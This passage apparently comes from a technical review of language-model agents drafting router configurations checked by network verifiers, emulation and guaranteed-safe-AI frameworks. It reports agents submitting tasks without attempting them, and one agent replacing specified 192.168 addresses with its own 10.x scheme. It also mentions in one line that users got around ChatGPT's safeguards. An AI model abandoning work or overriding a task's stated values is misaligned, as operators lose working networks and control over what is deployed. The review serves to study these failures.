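Thinking helped the other three models but reduced deepseek-v4-pro's full passes from 85.2% to 73.8%. Liu and colleagues link the decline to early submissions, in which the agent submits without trying to configure anything. These rose from zero to 7.9% of runs. With thinking on, the model sometimes wrote several actions in one turn, although the interface accepts only one. After the error message, it submitted the task instead of sending the actions one by one.

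Early submissions explain only part of the decline. If the tasks submitted early were of average difficulty, the model would have passed about 85% of them with thinking off, which would account for 6.7 of the 11.4 points lost. The share of runs in which the agent tried to configure the network but submitted a wrong result also rose, from 3.3% to 9.8%.

The early submissions reflect a problem with the interface more than a lack of networking knowledge. A program around the model could reject a submission when the agent has changed nothing, or carry out only the first action when the agent issues several.

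Agents also had trouble recognizing when they had finished. With thinking off, deepseek-v4-pro reached the turn limit without submitting in 23.5% of its runs. In about half of those runs, the network already passed every test.

### How checking helped the stronger agents

The DeepSeek agents spent 52% to 59% of their actions on diagnostic commands, not counting submissions and requests to read configurations. The agents based on qwen3-8B spent a much larger share on changing the configuration. This difference doesn't prove that checking caused the better results, since stronger models may be better at both, but one successful run shows how checking can help.

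The run used four routers in a ring: Core, Aria, Eason and Brick. The routers ran RIP, which prefers the path with the fewest hops and treats 16 hops as unreachable. One goal was to make traffic to 1.1.1.0/24 enter Core from Brick's side. Another was to make 111.111.111.0/24 reachable from every router except Eason.

For the first goal, the agent applied an offset list, which adds hops to chosen routes, to the announcements from Core to Aria. It then applied a second offset list for the other goal to the same interface in the same direction. Core accepted the command without an error but replaced the first list. The agent discovered this only when it looked up Aria's route and found that traffic still took the direct link to Core. It read Core's configuration, restored the first list and moved the second restriction to Eason. After 19 turns, the network passed every hidden test.

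A verifier could predict this failure only if someone had included the replacement rule in its model of the router.

### Four kinds of failure

Liu and colleagues sort the failures into four categories but do not report how common each one was.

In cases of *knowledge deficiency*, the agent lacked information about the right protocol feature or command. One task required summarizing RIP routes, which means announcing one large prefix in place of several small ones. Instead of using RIP's own command for this, the agent created static routes and redistributed them, a workaround meant for BGP or OSPF. The summary never appeared, and the extra changes disrupted other parts of the RIP configuration.

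*Unproductive hesitation* is checking without making progress. In a task involving BGP sessions between networks, an agent kept looking at its neighbors and advertised routes but never finished setting up the sessions and announcements.

*Premature abandonment* covers the early submissions described above. In one task about BGP peer groups, which let several neighbors share settings, the agent took no valid action in its first turn and submitted in its second. Other models solved the same task completely.

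The last category, *specification deviation*, is the most worrying for real networks. In a task about connecting sites through a virtual local network, the agent replaced the specified 192.168 addresses with 10.x addresses. The new configuration was reasonable in itself, but it failed the tests for the original addresses. In a running network, such a change could cut off every device that still uses the old addresses. Liu and colleagues suggest that a program check each command before it runs and block any that would overwrite a value specified in the task.

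### What emulation covers and what it leaves untested

The main advantage of emulation is coverage. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, 2026) explains that emulation supports every feature of the router image, while a verifier supports only the features someone has added to its model.

Emulation can also show what happens during a change. *NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) applies the same commands a second time and tests whether the configuration still works. In the paper's example, one command stops OSPF from forming connections on any interface, and the next enables them again on the interface that needs them. The routers may lose their connection between the two commands, but a verifier that computes only the final routes would miss this because the final configuration is the same as before.

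However, emulation needs much more computing power and time than a model of the network, and it still leaves out the router's hardware, according to *Aether*, a paper from Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026). Twabi and colleagues add that tests can fail for reasons unrelated to the configuration, for example because a program misreads a router's output or because the routers don't settle on their routes within the time limit.

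Each test covers only one situation, which is the more basic limitation. A successful `ping` shows only that one kind of packet gets through and a reply comes back. Some researchers propose taking the forwarding tables from emulated routers and having a verifier check them for all packets.

Even that would cover only one set of link failures and outside announcements. A network with 50 links has 1 + 50 + 1,225 = 1,276 situations with at most two failed links. If the network took 30 seconds to settle in each one, which is how long the agent waited in the RIP example, testing them one after another would take more than ten hours. Outside announcements multiply the number of cases. A symbolic verifier can cover all the cases in one query, although Protogeros and colleagues note that running every case may be faster for single link failures.

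Emulation also finds only the problems that the tests look for. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that NetConfArena tests for unwanted behavior only where a task explicitly prohibits it. An agent could therefore pass every test and still leak routes or break traffic that the task does not mention, so the full-pass rates are upper limits on how often the agents left the whole network working correctly.

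Suppose a task requires BGP sessions with two providers and requires the organization's prefix to reach both. An agent that sets up the sessions without export filters can pass, even if the routers now announce each provider's routes to the other. The task has no requirement about transit, so the tests don't check for it. A verifier without a no-transit rule in its specification would accept the configuration too. Requirements derived from a working network, as in Cornetto, would catch many side effects of this kind. Liu and colleagues plan to broaden their tests with formal verifiers.

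## Mistakes that verifiers catch and mistakes that pass

A verifier can detect a mistake only if it has the information needed to recognize it. It needs the grammar of the vendor's configuration language to catch a misspelled command, and it needs a statement of the policy and an accurate model of the routers to catch a configuration that violates a policy. The table sorts mistakes in router configurations by what a verifier needs to catch them.

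| Mistake | What a verifier needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | A parser for the configuration language | GPT-4 writes a range inside a Juniper prefix list |
| Mismatch with the topology | A description of the routers and links | An interface has the address 2.0.0.2 instead of 2.0.0.1 |
| Wrong policy behavior | A specification of the policy | A translated filter rejects 1.2.3.0/25, which the original accepted |
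| Requirement nobody stated | The missing requirement | An agent connects two providers without export filters, and the task doesn't mention transit |
| Unmodeled feature | Support for the feature in the parser and the model | Batfish skips the lines that turn on MPLS |
| Wrongly modeled feature | A corrected model, or real router software for comparison | Batfish predicts that a router drops traffic that it would actually forward |
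| Untested environment | A check that includes the failure or announcement | A backup router's list omits a customer prefix, but every link is up during the check |
| Transient or load-related fault | A model of timing and traffic volume | Links stay congested for tens of minutes after a cable cut |

The experiments with language models mainly measured invalid syntax, topology mismatches and wrong policy behavior, and the verifiers usually caught these mistakes. Other mistakes can pass verification.

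### Requirements that nobody stated

A configuration can satisfy its specification and still do too much. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Network Verification via Localized Subspecification*, give the example of an organization that must not announce any prefix inside 10.0.0.0/16 to other networks. A rule that rejects all routes on either of these lists meets the requirement:

```
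ip prefix-list EXACT permit 10.0.0.0/16 ge 16
ip prefix-list BROAD permit 10.0.0.0/8 ge 8
```

The second list covers 256 times as many addresses, so the router also suppresses legitimate routes. A verifier accepts both versions because no requirement protects those routes.

A reviewer who knows what configurations normally look like could notice such a mistake without a specification. *CAIP* (Jiang, Gember-Jacobson and Feamster, 2024) uses a language model as the reviewer. Its system examines a configuration line by line and collects three kinds of context for each line: its neighbors in the same section, similar lines elsewhere, and the definitions it refers to. For a line that applies an ACL to an interface, the context would include the interface's other settings, the ACLs on other interfaces, and the rules of the ACL itself. The language model then requests the context it needs over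 several rounds. The system doesn't put the whole file in one prompt because irrelevant lines distracted the models of the time.

On real configurations with artificial errors, CAIP was at least 30% more accurate than model-checking verifiers such as Batfish, consistency checkers, and language models that read the file in separate chunks. It also found more than 20 previously unnoticed misconfigurations in a campus network.

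Model checkers look only for violations of the policies they receive, so the comparison with them depends on those policies. A language model can flag an interface whose ACL differs from the ACLs on similar interfaces, even if no policy mentions it. But the difference may be deliberate, and mistakes may remain even when the model flags nothing. CAIP is therefore a useful addition to a verifier but a poor replacement for one. Its careful selection of context may also matter less now, since newer models in the Cornetto benchmark usually repaired networks better when they had all the files.

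### Explaining why a configuration passed

Verifiers give engineers a counterexample to investigate when they reject a configuration, but they usually don't show which lines made the requirement hold when they accept one. Zhang and colleagues built SpecLens to identify those lines.

For each line or value in an accepted configuration, SpecLens computes the condition that it must meet for the requirement to keep holding. Let C be the configuration, φ the specification and h one location in the file. C[h ← g] is the same configuration with the text g at that location. SpecLens looks for a condition ψ(h) such that

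if g satisfies ψ(h), then C[h ← g] satisfies φ

For a prefix-list line of the form `permit p ge l` in the example above, the condition is that p covers all of 10.0.0.0/16 and l is at most 16. An engineer who compares this condition with the second list can see that the list is broader than necessary.

SpecLens finds the conditions in three steps:

1. Batfish simulates the network and determines the best route at every router.
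2. For each router, SpecLens assumes that the neighbors keep their best routes and requires the router to make the same choice as before.
3. It replaces the value at h with an unknown, and a solver simplifies the resulting constraints.

Treating the routers separately makes the calculation feasible. For the Internet2 network, it took about 10 minutes per destination prefix, and only 1.8% of locations had any condition to meet. But treating them separately also means that SpecLens can warn against harmless edits, such as one that moves traffic to another working path. Two edits that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, if two lines permit the same prefix, an engineer can delete either one but not both. SpecLens therefore computes a joint condition for edits in several places.

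Zhang and colleagues tested the explanations with 15 network operators and 8 graduate students, who had to decide which edits would preserve a given property. With the explanations, accuracy was 52% higher and the tasks took 23% less time. The gain in accuracy was statistically significant only for the two harder tasks, and the gain in speed only for one of them. Operators improved less than students (39% compared with 164%), mainly because their scores without the explanations were already higher.

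Participants could also use AI assistants. In one case, an assistant correctly explained what a route-map line did but missed its effect on a later policy, and the operator approved an unsafe change. A sound condition for the line would have covered that effect.

SpecLens might also help engineers notice missing requirements. Suppose a language model writes a filter that blocks transit traffic, but the specification mentions only reachability. The filter has no condition to meet, so the verifier would accept the configuration without the filter. Either the filter is unnecessary or the specification is incomplete. But an engineer could not investigate every such line, because about 98% of the locations in Internet2 had no condition for a given prefix. The study did not test this use, since the participants received the properties in advance.

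### Lines that the verifier does not understand

A parser may not support every valid configuration line. According to Batfish's *Configuration file annotation*, Batfish ignores all or part of a line if it does not recognize the syntax, does not support the feature, or its developers consider the line irrelevant to the network model. The query `initIssues` reports unrecognized syntax and unsupported features, but not lines ignored as irrelevant. To see those lines, an engineer has to run a separate tool that marks them "silently ignored".

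Batfish's *Snapshot Input* describes another query, `parseWarning`, which returns the text and line number of each problematic line. The query `fileParseStatus` shows whether Batfish parsed a file completely, partially or not at all.

A verifier that parses only part of a configuration can miss a lot. In *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025) simplified production configurations for Arista routers to between 62 and 82 lines each. Batfish failed to recognize 38 to 42 lines per file. Some of these had no effect on routing, such as settings for power management and indicator lights, but others turned on MPLS. Batfish also failed at the parsing stage on all 1,500 unsimplified production configurations they tried.

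Lines that Batfish doesn't recognize are a bigger problem in a language model's draft than in a file from a working router. The working router evidently accepts the lines, so a warning probably means that Batfish doesn't support them. In a new draft, it may mean that the model invented the command.

If a drafting loop treats every Batfish warning about an unsupported line as an error, the model may delete or rewrite correct lines until only supported features remain. If the loop ignores the warnings, Batfish checks the network without those lines, and the draft can pass even if they contain mistakes.

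One solution is to tell the model to use only syntax that the verifier supports. Brown and colleagues report that some engineers already limit themselves this way when they design new networks. When a network needs an unsupported feature, loading the draft onto an emulated router at least shows whether the command exists.

### Why few operators use verifiers

Krentsel and colleagues at Google surveyed 30 network engineers and interviewed another ten. About two thirds of those surveyed had heard of network verification, but only 30% had tried to use it. Two of the ten interviewees had tried Batfish in production, and none was using it at the time. Among survey respondents who knew of verification tools, 74% named missing support for their protocols or features as one of the biggest barriers.

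The survey is small (the 74% is only about 15 people), and the researchers recruited through online forums and personal contacts, so the percentages are rough. Batfish also has many users, including large companies.

Researchers disagree about the main obstacle to adoption. Brown and colleagues blame the lack of automation in most networks. When engineers type changes directly into a router, they often have no file to check beforehand. Zhang and colleagues consider missing explanations a key reason. Language models could help with automation, since a drafting loop produces a complete file before anyone touches the router. They do not help with missing features, and they could make that problem worse by using commands that the organization's engineers have avoided.

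### Errors in the models of routers

Even when a verifier supports a feature, its model of the feature can be wrong. Metha, a program by Birkner and colleagues, tests verifiers for such errors. It generates configurations for a small network, loads them into both the verifier and real router software, and compares the resulting routing tables. The tests cover every pair of the chosen features, with numerical settings at their minimum, their maximum and one value in between. When the tables differ, Metha removes statements from the configurations until it has isolated the ones responsible.

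Metha found 62 bugs in three tools: 29 in Batfish, 30 in NV (a language for modeling and verifying routing protocols) and 3 in the simulator C-BGP. The Batfish and NV developers confirmed all 59 bugs in their tools. Ten bugs caused a crash, and the other 52 produced wrong results without any warning.

One of the bugs could hide a security hole. Suppose a company's zone 51 hosts critical systems in 200.51.0.0/24, and no other zone may reach them. The border routers should block this traffic with an ACL, but someone forgot the ACL in zone 10. The router there also has a leftover command:

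```
aggregate-address 128.0.0.0 128.0.0.0
```

The command tells the router to announce one large prefix that covers half of all addresses, including those of zone 51. While the command is active, the router also installs a route that discards traffic to any address in that range for which it has no more specific route. A real Cisco router activates the command only if it has a BGP route inside the range, and here it has none. Batfish activated the command because of a non-BGP route, so it predicted that zone 10 would drop the traffic. It reported that zone 51 was isolated, although zone 10 could reach it.

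Metha tested the 2021 versions of the verifiers, and the developers have used its reports to fix bugs, so the causes of such errors now matter more than the individual bugs. Brown and colleagues found that differences between versions of router software rarely caused errors in Batfish. Most errors came from undocumented behavior, especially when configurations departed from common patterns. Since 2019, Batfish's developers have tested such departures by comparing its results with small emulated networks, and they repeat the comparisons daily as the code changes.

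They also compare Batfish's engine for analyzing sets of packets with its simpler engine for tracing individual packets. This revealed errors in features such as address translation. In 2023 Brown and colleagues were still planning the same comparison for ACLs and routing policies, which the queries `searchFilters` and `searchRoutePolicies` analyze. Much of the work with language models uses these queries.

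A verifier can contain the same error as the language model it checks. Zhang and colleagues compared Batfish with the symbolic verifier Minesweeper, using code from March 2021, and found that Minesweeper kept a route's existing communities when a configuration used `set community`. On a real router, the command erases them unless the line ends with `additive`, which GPT-4 kept leaving out. Minesweeper would therefore have missed the leak that this mistake can cause in the three-router no-transit example.

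A verifier can also raise false alarms when its model of a router is wrong, as may have happened with GPT-4's repeated `match community` lines. Krentsel and colleagues connected three emulated Arista routers in a row. The routers could all reach each other, but Batfish predicted no route from R2 to R1. R1's file gave an interface's address before the command `no switchport`, which makes it a routed interface. Batfish expected the opposite order and ignored the address. It also rejected a valid command that turned on the routing protocol. A language model given these reports would have had to fix a configuration that already worked.

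Brown and colleagues argue that a verifier can be useful even if its model is imperfect. One engineer planned to change how a network connected to its transit provider and expected to edit only two border routers, but checks with Batfish showed that ten devices needed new configurations. An engineer benefits from every real problem a verifier finds. A drafting loop relies more heavily on the verifier, because the loop stops once the verifier accepts a draft.

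The risk from false acceptance also depends on how often the language model is right. Let p be the share of drafts that are correct, and ε the share of faulty drafts that the verifier wrongly accepts. If every correct draft passes, the share of accepted drafts that are faulty is

(1 − p)ε / (p + (1 − p)ε)

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct draft and 2% of faulty ones. If half of all drafts are correct, about 2% of the accepted drafts are faulty. If only 5% are correct, about 28% of the accepted drafts are faulty. The same verifier therefore provides much weaker assurance on tasks where the model rarely succeeds and the loop tries many drafts.

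### Verification without a model of the routers

Krentsel and colleagues propose replacing the simulated control plane with real router software to avoid errors in the simulator's model. They call this model-free verification. Once the routes in the emulated network settle, a program copies the forwarding tables into Batfish, whose verification engine checks them for all possible packets. Engineers can use the same Batfish queries as before.

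In a test with six emulated routers, the researchers shut down one BGP session, and the system correctly identified the lost connections. They also emulated a 30-router section of a production network, with millions of routes from each outside neighbor. The emulator took 12 to 17 minutes to start, and the routes then settled in about 3 minutes. A loop that needed 20 drafts would therefore spend about an hour waiting for routes to settle, which is slow but practical for a planned change.

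Model-free verification still checks one environment at a time, and even one environment can have several outcomes. Brown and colleagues describe two border routers that each prefer to send traffic through the other. When both learn the same prefix from outside, the final routes depend on which router learned it first. Batfish fixes the order of events to make its results repeatable, so it computes only one outcome, and a single emulation also produces only one. A requirement can hold in the outcome that was checked but fail in the other. Krentsel and colleagues suggest repeating the emulation, which makes both outcomes more likely to appear but doesn't guarantee it.

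Some faults do not appear in the final routes. After a major link failure in Google's network, the timers in two router makers' software interacted badly, and the routers took tens of minutes to find new paths while traffic was severely congested. In another case, a hardware fault kept a router from loading the forwarding entries its software had computed. A check of the computed routes would have missed both faults. Emulation can reproduce some timing problems but not hardware faults.

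### A verifier that a coding agent extends

In model-free verification, one query can no longer cover many environments, which is the main advantage of a symbolic model. In August 2026 Protogeros and colleagues proposed keeping the model but having a coding agent write it. The agent extends the verifier until its results match those of an oracle, a trusted source for the routes a network will compute. The oracle can be a simulator, an emulator or the network itself.

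A symbolic model describes many environments and an oracle computes only one, so the two are not directly comparable. Protogeros and colleagues solve this with two queries for each test. Let e be the test's environment and RT the routing table from the oracle. For each route r in RT, let r# be the unknown that represents the same route in the symbolic model. A solver then checks two formulas:

1. e ∧ ⋀ (r = r#) must have a solution. The model must allow the routes that the oracle computed.
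2. e ∧ ⋁ (r ≠ r#) must have no solution. The model must not allow any other routes.

The symbol ⋀ means the condition holds for every route, and ⋁ means it holds for at least one. The method assumes the network has only one possible outcome in each environment.

Suppose a router can reach a prefix through A or B, and the oracle shows that it chooses A. If the model allows only B, the first query fails. This is the more dangerous error, because the verifier may report that a network is safe without checking its actual behavior. If the model allows both A and B, the second query fails, and the verifier may raise false alarms about traffic through B.

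When a query fails, the coding agent receives the test and the oracle's routes, and edits the verifier. The system then repeats all earlier tests to check that the edit has not broken another feature. Once everything passes, a second agent reads the new code and designs tests that might expose errors in it. The process ends when all tests pass and the second agent has no more tests to suggest.

The starting point was a verifier of about 3,000 lines that modeled BGP and simple shortest-path routing. The agents added three features:

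- **OSPF areas**, which divide a large network into parts that exchange summarized routes.
- **BGP route reflection**, in which central routers pass on BGP routes.
- **L3VPN over EVPN**, a way to keep several customers' routes separate on shared routers.

The coding agent was Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 5, and Opus designed the tests in every run.

| Feature | Oracle | Cost with Opus | Cost with Sonnet | Tests at the end (Opus / Sonnet) |
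|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSPF areas | Batfish | $41.80 | $35.80 | 544 / 648 |
| Route reflection | Batfish | $30.10 | $18.70 | 600 / 600 |
| L3VPN over EVPN | Emulated FRRouting routers | $37.20 | $25.00 | 596 / 582 |

All six verifiers passed all their tests. The smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on all three features. At these prices, an operator could extend a verifier whenever a draft needed an unsupported feature, instead of waiting for the verifier's developers to add it. Protogeros and colleagues suggest a separate verifier for each network, covering only what that network uses.

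A verifier can agree with the oracle and still be slow. Opus's version of OSPF areas did not finish checking all single link failures in a network of 18 routers within 20 minutes, while Sonnet's took 0.16 seconds. Opus reduced its time to 0.4 seconds after a general instruction to make the verifier scale.

### When router software departs from the standard

The work on route reflection shows why the agents needed an oracle. A reflected route carries an originator ID, which identifies the router that brought it into the network, and a cluster list, which records the reflectors it has passed through. If two routes tie on every earlier criterion, a router following the Internet standard prefers the one with the lower originator ID and compares the lengths of the cluster lists only if the IDs are the same, but FRRouting compares the lengths first.

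Suppose two routes tie up to this point:

| Route | Originator ID | Reflectors passed |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.1.1.1 | 2 |
| Y | 2.2.2.2 | 1 |

According to the standard, the router should choose X, but FRRouting chooses Y because Y's cluster list is shorter. A verifier that followed the standard would therefore predict the wrong path.

Both coding agents started with the order in the standard. They switched to FRRouting's order only after the test agent designed cases that revealed the difference. But the oracle for this feature was Batfish, a hand-written model of router behavior, rather than running routers, so the agents would have copied any error in the model.

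The L3VPN runs used real FRRouting software, which showed behavior that the standards do not describe. When two sites announce the same prefix, each site's router prefers its own route because of a setting that it does not share with other routers. The best route at one of these sites can therefore differ from the best route elsewhere in the network.

### Why agreement on tests is not proof

Protogeros and colleagues acknowledge that passing all the tests guarantees agreement only on those tests. They report that in every run, the configuration passed the initial tests but then failed some of the new ones, although their table lists no failing round for Sonnet's work on route reflection. Stopping after the initial tests would have left those errors in place.

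The final set of tests has the same weakness, because the process stops when the test agent has no new tests to propose, even if errors remain. The tests are also not a random sample of all possible cases, so passing them doesn't establish a limit on how often the verifier is wrong. With 600 randomly sampled tests, passing every one would show with 95% confidence that the verifier is wrong in at most 0.5% of cases. Even then, the errors may be concentrated in the situations that matter most to a particular network.

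Rare combinations are especially hard to test. To check the sixth step of a router's route selection, a test needs routes that tie on the first five. If random routes tied on each step 10% of the time, only one test in 100,000 would reach the sixth. The test agent does much better than random testing because it reads the code and constructs ties deliberately, but it has no method for covering every case.

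Protogeros and colleagues suggest measuring test coverage by deliberately changing small parts of the verifier. If no test fails after a change, the tests do not exercise that part. This would expose untested code, but not a feature that the verifier lacks. Each test also covers only one environment, while the verifier draws conclusions about all of them. The researchers leave open whether an oracle that answers for one environment at a time is enough to prove such a verifier correct.

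### When language models write both the configuration and the verifier

Language models that write both the configuration and the verifier can make the same mistake in both, as GPT-4 could when it wrote both the stanza and the specification for Clarify. In the route-reflection example, a model that relies only on the standard might design a network on the assumption that routers choose X. If a similar model wrote the verifier, also from the standard, the verifier would confirm the design, but FRRouting would send the traffic along Y.

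The oracle can correct a shared misconception because its answers do not come from a language model, but only if a test reveals the misconception, and language models also write most of the new tests. In half of the runs, Opus designed tests for a verifier that Opus had extended, so it could have overlooked the same case in both roles. Using a model from another developer to design tests would reduce this risk, although models trained on the same manuals and standards may still make some of the same mistakes.

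Each configuration that the language model drafts may be a case that the verifier's tests don't include, and the more drafts it makes, the more likely it is to produce one that the verifier handles wrongly. An engineer could address this by using the accepted draft itself as a test. The emulator would run it in a few important environments, such as normal operation and the failure of each border router, and the two queries would compare the results with the verifier's model. If they disagreed, the engineer would know before installing the file that the acceptance was unreliable. If they agreed, the verifier's conclusions about the remaining environments would still depend on its model, but that model would have passed a test on this configuration.

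## How far the setup is an example of guaranteed-safe AI

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals in which an AI system comes with a proof that its effects on the world will stay acceptable, or at least a calculated limit on the risk that they won't. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that tests can reveal dangerous behavior but cannot rule it out. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

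The drafting loop for router configurations resembles proposals for guaranteed-safe AI because a language model drafts a file and a separate program checks whether the file meets a formal requirement.

### The definition

Dalrymple and colleagues require three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* determines whether the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right. The components must also satisfy three conditions:

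- The specification reflects how much risk society accepts, which people should ideally decide collectively.
- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges with more computation.
- The world model covers all future effects that matter to the specification. Where it cannot be exact, it should allow too many possibilities rather than too few.

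In the formal version, a policy π chooses the next action based on everything the system has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ(π, m) is a number from 0 to 1, which the verifier V computes or estimates. The system is guaranteed safe if V(π, m) lies in a permissible range.

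The world model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainties have no known probability. A network operator can estimate how often a link fails, but not how likely a neighboring network is to announce a particular wrong route.

### The drafting loop in these terms

A finished configuration fits the definition of a policy. The routers that run it observe announcements and link failures, and the configuration determines which routes they announce and where they send packets. The other parts correspond as follows:

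| Framework | Drafting loop |
|---|---|
| Policy | The drafted configuration |
| World model | The verifier's model of the routers, with the environments it considers |
| Safety specification | Requirements such as no-transit, or the original Cisco file in a translation |
| Verifier | The program that checks the requirements, such as a Batfish search or Lightyear |
| AI system that proposes the output | GPT-4 or another language model, which nobody has to trust |

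Here ψ is 1 if the configuration meets every requirement in every environment considered and 0 otherwise, and only 1 is acceptable. Batfish contains both a world model and a verifier. The world model can be wrong about when a router activates a command, and the verifier can fail to find a packet that the model would let through.

The guarantee covers the configuration file, not the language model. This fits the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues, which does not depend on how an AI system produces its outputs, as long as the verifier has to approve them. Some of the experiments did not require this approval. The agent of Asadli and colleagues could submit a repair that had failed verification, and the agents in NetConfArena applied commands directly to the emulated routers.

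### Whether anyone has proposed this application

Dalrymple and colleagues give eight examples of possible applications, and none is network configuration. The closest is translating a program from one language to another, such as from C to Rust. Its specification requires the new program to be equivalent to the old one and free of certain security flaws. The Cisco-to-Juniper experiment required only equivalence, so it could not catch security flaws copied from the original.

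The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple originally directed. In the programme's original thesis, from early 2024, ARIA suggested steering radio beams and dividing up channels in 5G networks as one early demonstration. Ammann's May 2026 thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, lists telecommunications network optimization as a possible application but does not mention router configuration.

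The programme's work on cybersecurity comes closer to this setup. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a demonstration. A £20 million call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), includes the network perimeters of critical infrastructure among its targets. But the call defines "pure cyber" attacks as those that exploit the behavior of code, and excludes misconfiguration from that definition.

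A proof that a firewall's software applies its rules exactly as written does not help if an engineer puts the rules in the wrong order. Checking the rules themselves, as Batfish does with ACLs, would complement a verified firewall.

The mapping in the table is therefore an interpretation of the 2024 definition, not an application that Dalrymple and colleagues or Ammann proposed.

### The levels of each component

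Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways to build each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Each column below is a separate scale, so Level 3 in one does not correspond to Level 3 in another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
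| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties | Test templates with random variation |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic in which neural networks represent some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
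| 5 | None needed; the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic method that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with known coverage after a finite time |
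| 9 | | | Sound upper limit on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They consider a verifier at Level 8 or higher necessary for strong guarantees.

Methods for checking configurations rank very differently on these scales. The verifier's level also depends on whether the claim covers one environment or all of them.

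| Method | World model | Verifier, for one environment | Verifier, for all environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation in Batfish | About 3 | 9 | 1 or 2 |
| Symbolic proof over environments, as in Lightyear | About 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Emulation with test commands | Closest to 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Language model as judge, as in INTA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Batfish simulates routers with a model that people wrote and anyone can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues expect hand-written models to reach Level 4 or 5, but Batfish's does not meet their definition of Level 4 because nobody has proved that it agrees with real routers. Level 3 fits better, though even that is generous given the bugs that Metha found. A verifier that a coding agent has extended would be at Level 2 or 3, depending on how thoroughly people audit the new code.

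Once Batfish has simulated an environment, it checks all possible packets, so the result is a proof for that environment. For other environments, the simulation is only a test. An engineer can raise the level by simulating failures systematically. In the earlier example of a network with 50 links, simulating normal operation and the failure of each link on its own covers 51 of the 1,276 cases with at most two failed links, or 4%. The engineer then knows exactly how much remains unchecked, which is the main requirement of Level 8.

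Lightyear's symbolic proof covers every route announcement from outside the network and every combination of failures, so it reaches Level 9. The three-fact argument for no-transit is short enough for a person to follow, but a program has to check the individual policies, so the whole proof does not quite reach Level 10.

**Emulation.** Emulated routers usually behave more like real ones than Batfish's model does. Emulation still ranks lower because the scales measure assurance, and the only way to learn what an emulated network does in a given situation is to run it. In that respect it resembles a Level 1 simulator, although it runs real software instead of a trained model. If a program copies the emulated routers' forwarding tables into Batfish, the verifier reaches Level 9 for that one environment.

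The 9s in the table depend on the verifier's own code being correct. When Batfish finds no counterexample, it returns an empty result, not a proof that a second program could check. Dalrymple and colleagues prefer verifiers that produce such a proof, because a few hundred lines of code can check it, however complicated the program that found it. A counterexample from Batfish is easy to test on an emulated router, but its acceptance of a configuration is not.

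The specifications are mostly at Level 3, since requirements such as reachability and no-transit are limited and easy to express formally. Clarify's specifications look like Level 5, because GPT-4 writes them and the user checks them, but they describe only one stanza. Cornetto's mined requirements do not fit the scale well, because no language model wrote them, but no person audited them either, and there are far too many for anyone to audit.

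### Why router configuration is an easy case

Routers run software that people designed, so the world model here mostly has to describe other programs, whose rules an engineer can look up or discover by experiment. Someone modeling a patient or an economy has no comparable set of rules to work from.

The outputs are also short texts in a restricted language, which lets verifiers work without human help. According to ARIA, proving the correctness of seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. Batfish checks millions of lines of configuration within minutes. This comparison overstates Batfish's advantage, because the seL4 proof covers the program's complete behavior, while Batfish checks selected properties against a model that has not been proved correct. But most questions engineers have about a configuration concern those selected properties.

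It also helps that the check runs before anyone installs the file, and that a person can refuse a draft even after the verifier accepts it. Refusal is usually safe because the old configuration stays in place. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast this kind of system with a self-driving car, whose controller cannot just switch off in traffic and so needs a trustworthy backup that can bring the car to a safe state. For a planned change to a working network, the backup is the file already on the router. Refusing an urgent repair, however, leaves the outage in place.

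### No requirements about harm to people

The experiments specify where packets and routes may go, whereas the definition of guaranteed-safe AI requires a specification that reflects acceptable risk to society. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining harm with a causal model. The model gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1 and includes a default value for what people can normally expect. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

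Suppose a hospital's network carries emergency calls. A call that connects immediately has the value 1, a call that takes a slow backup path has 0.8, and a call that fails has 0. The default is 0.8. If a new configuration breaks the main path but calls still use the backup, the value is 0.8 and there is no harm. If it breaks both paths, the value is 0, and since the old configuration would have given 1, the change causes harm. With a default of 1, even the slow backup would count as harm, so choosing the default means deciding what patients are entitled to.

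Batfish could determine which path the calls take but could not assign the values. It has no information about whether the staff have mobile phones or which address belongs to the emergency service. Cornetto scores a lost route to an emergency service the same as a lost route to a printer.

An operator could approximate harm by listing the critical services and requiring each to stay reachable after any two link failures. This approximation works only as long as the list is complete. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that normally tracks harm can stop doing so once a capable system optimizes for that measure.

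### No limit on the world model's error

A proof about a model becomes a guarantee about the real network only if the model's own error is known. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, then it meets the specification in reality with a probability of at least

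(1 − ε)ⁿ

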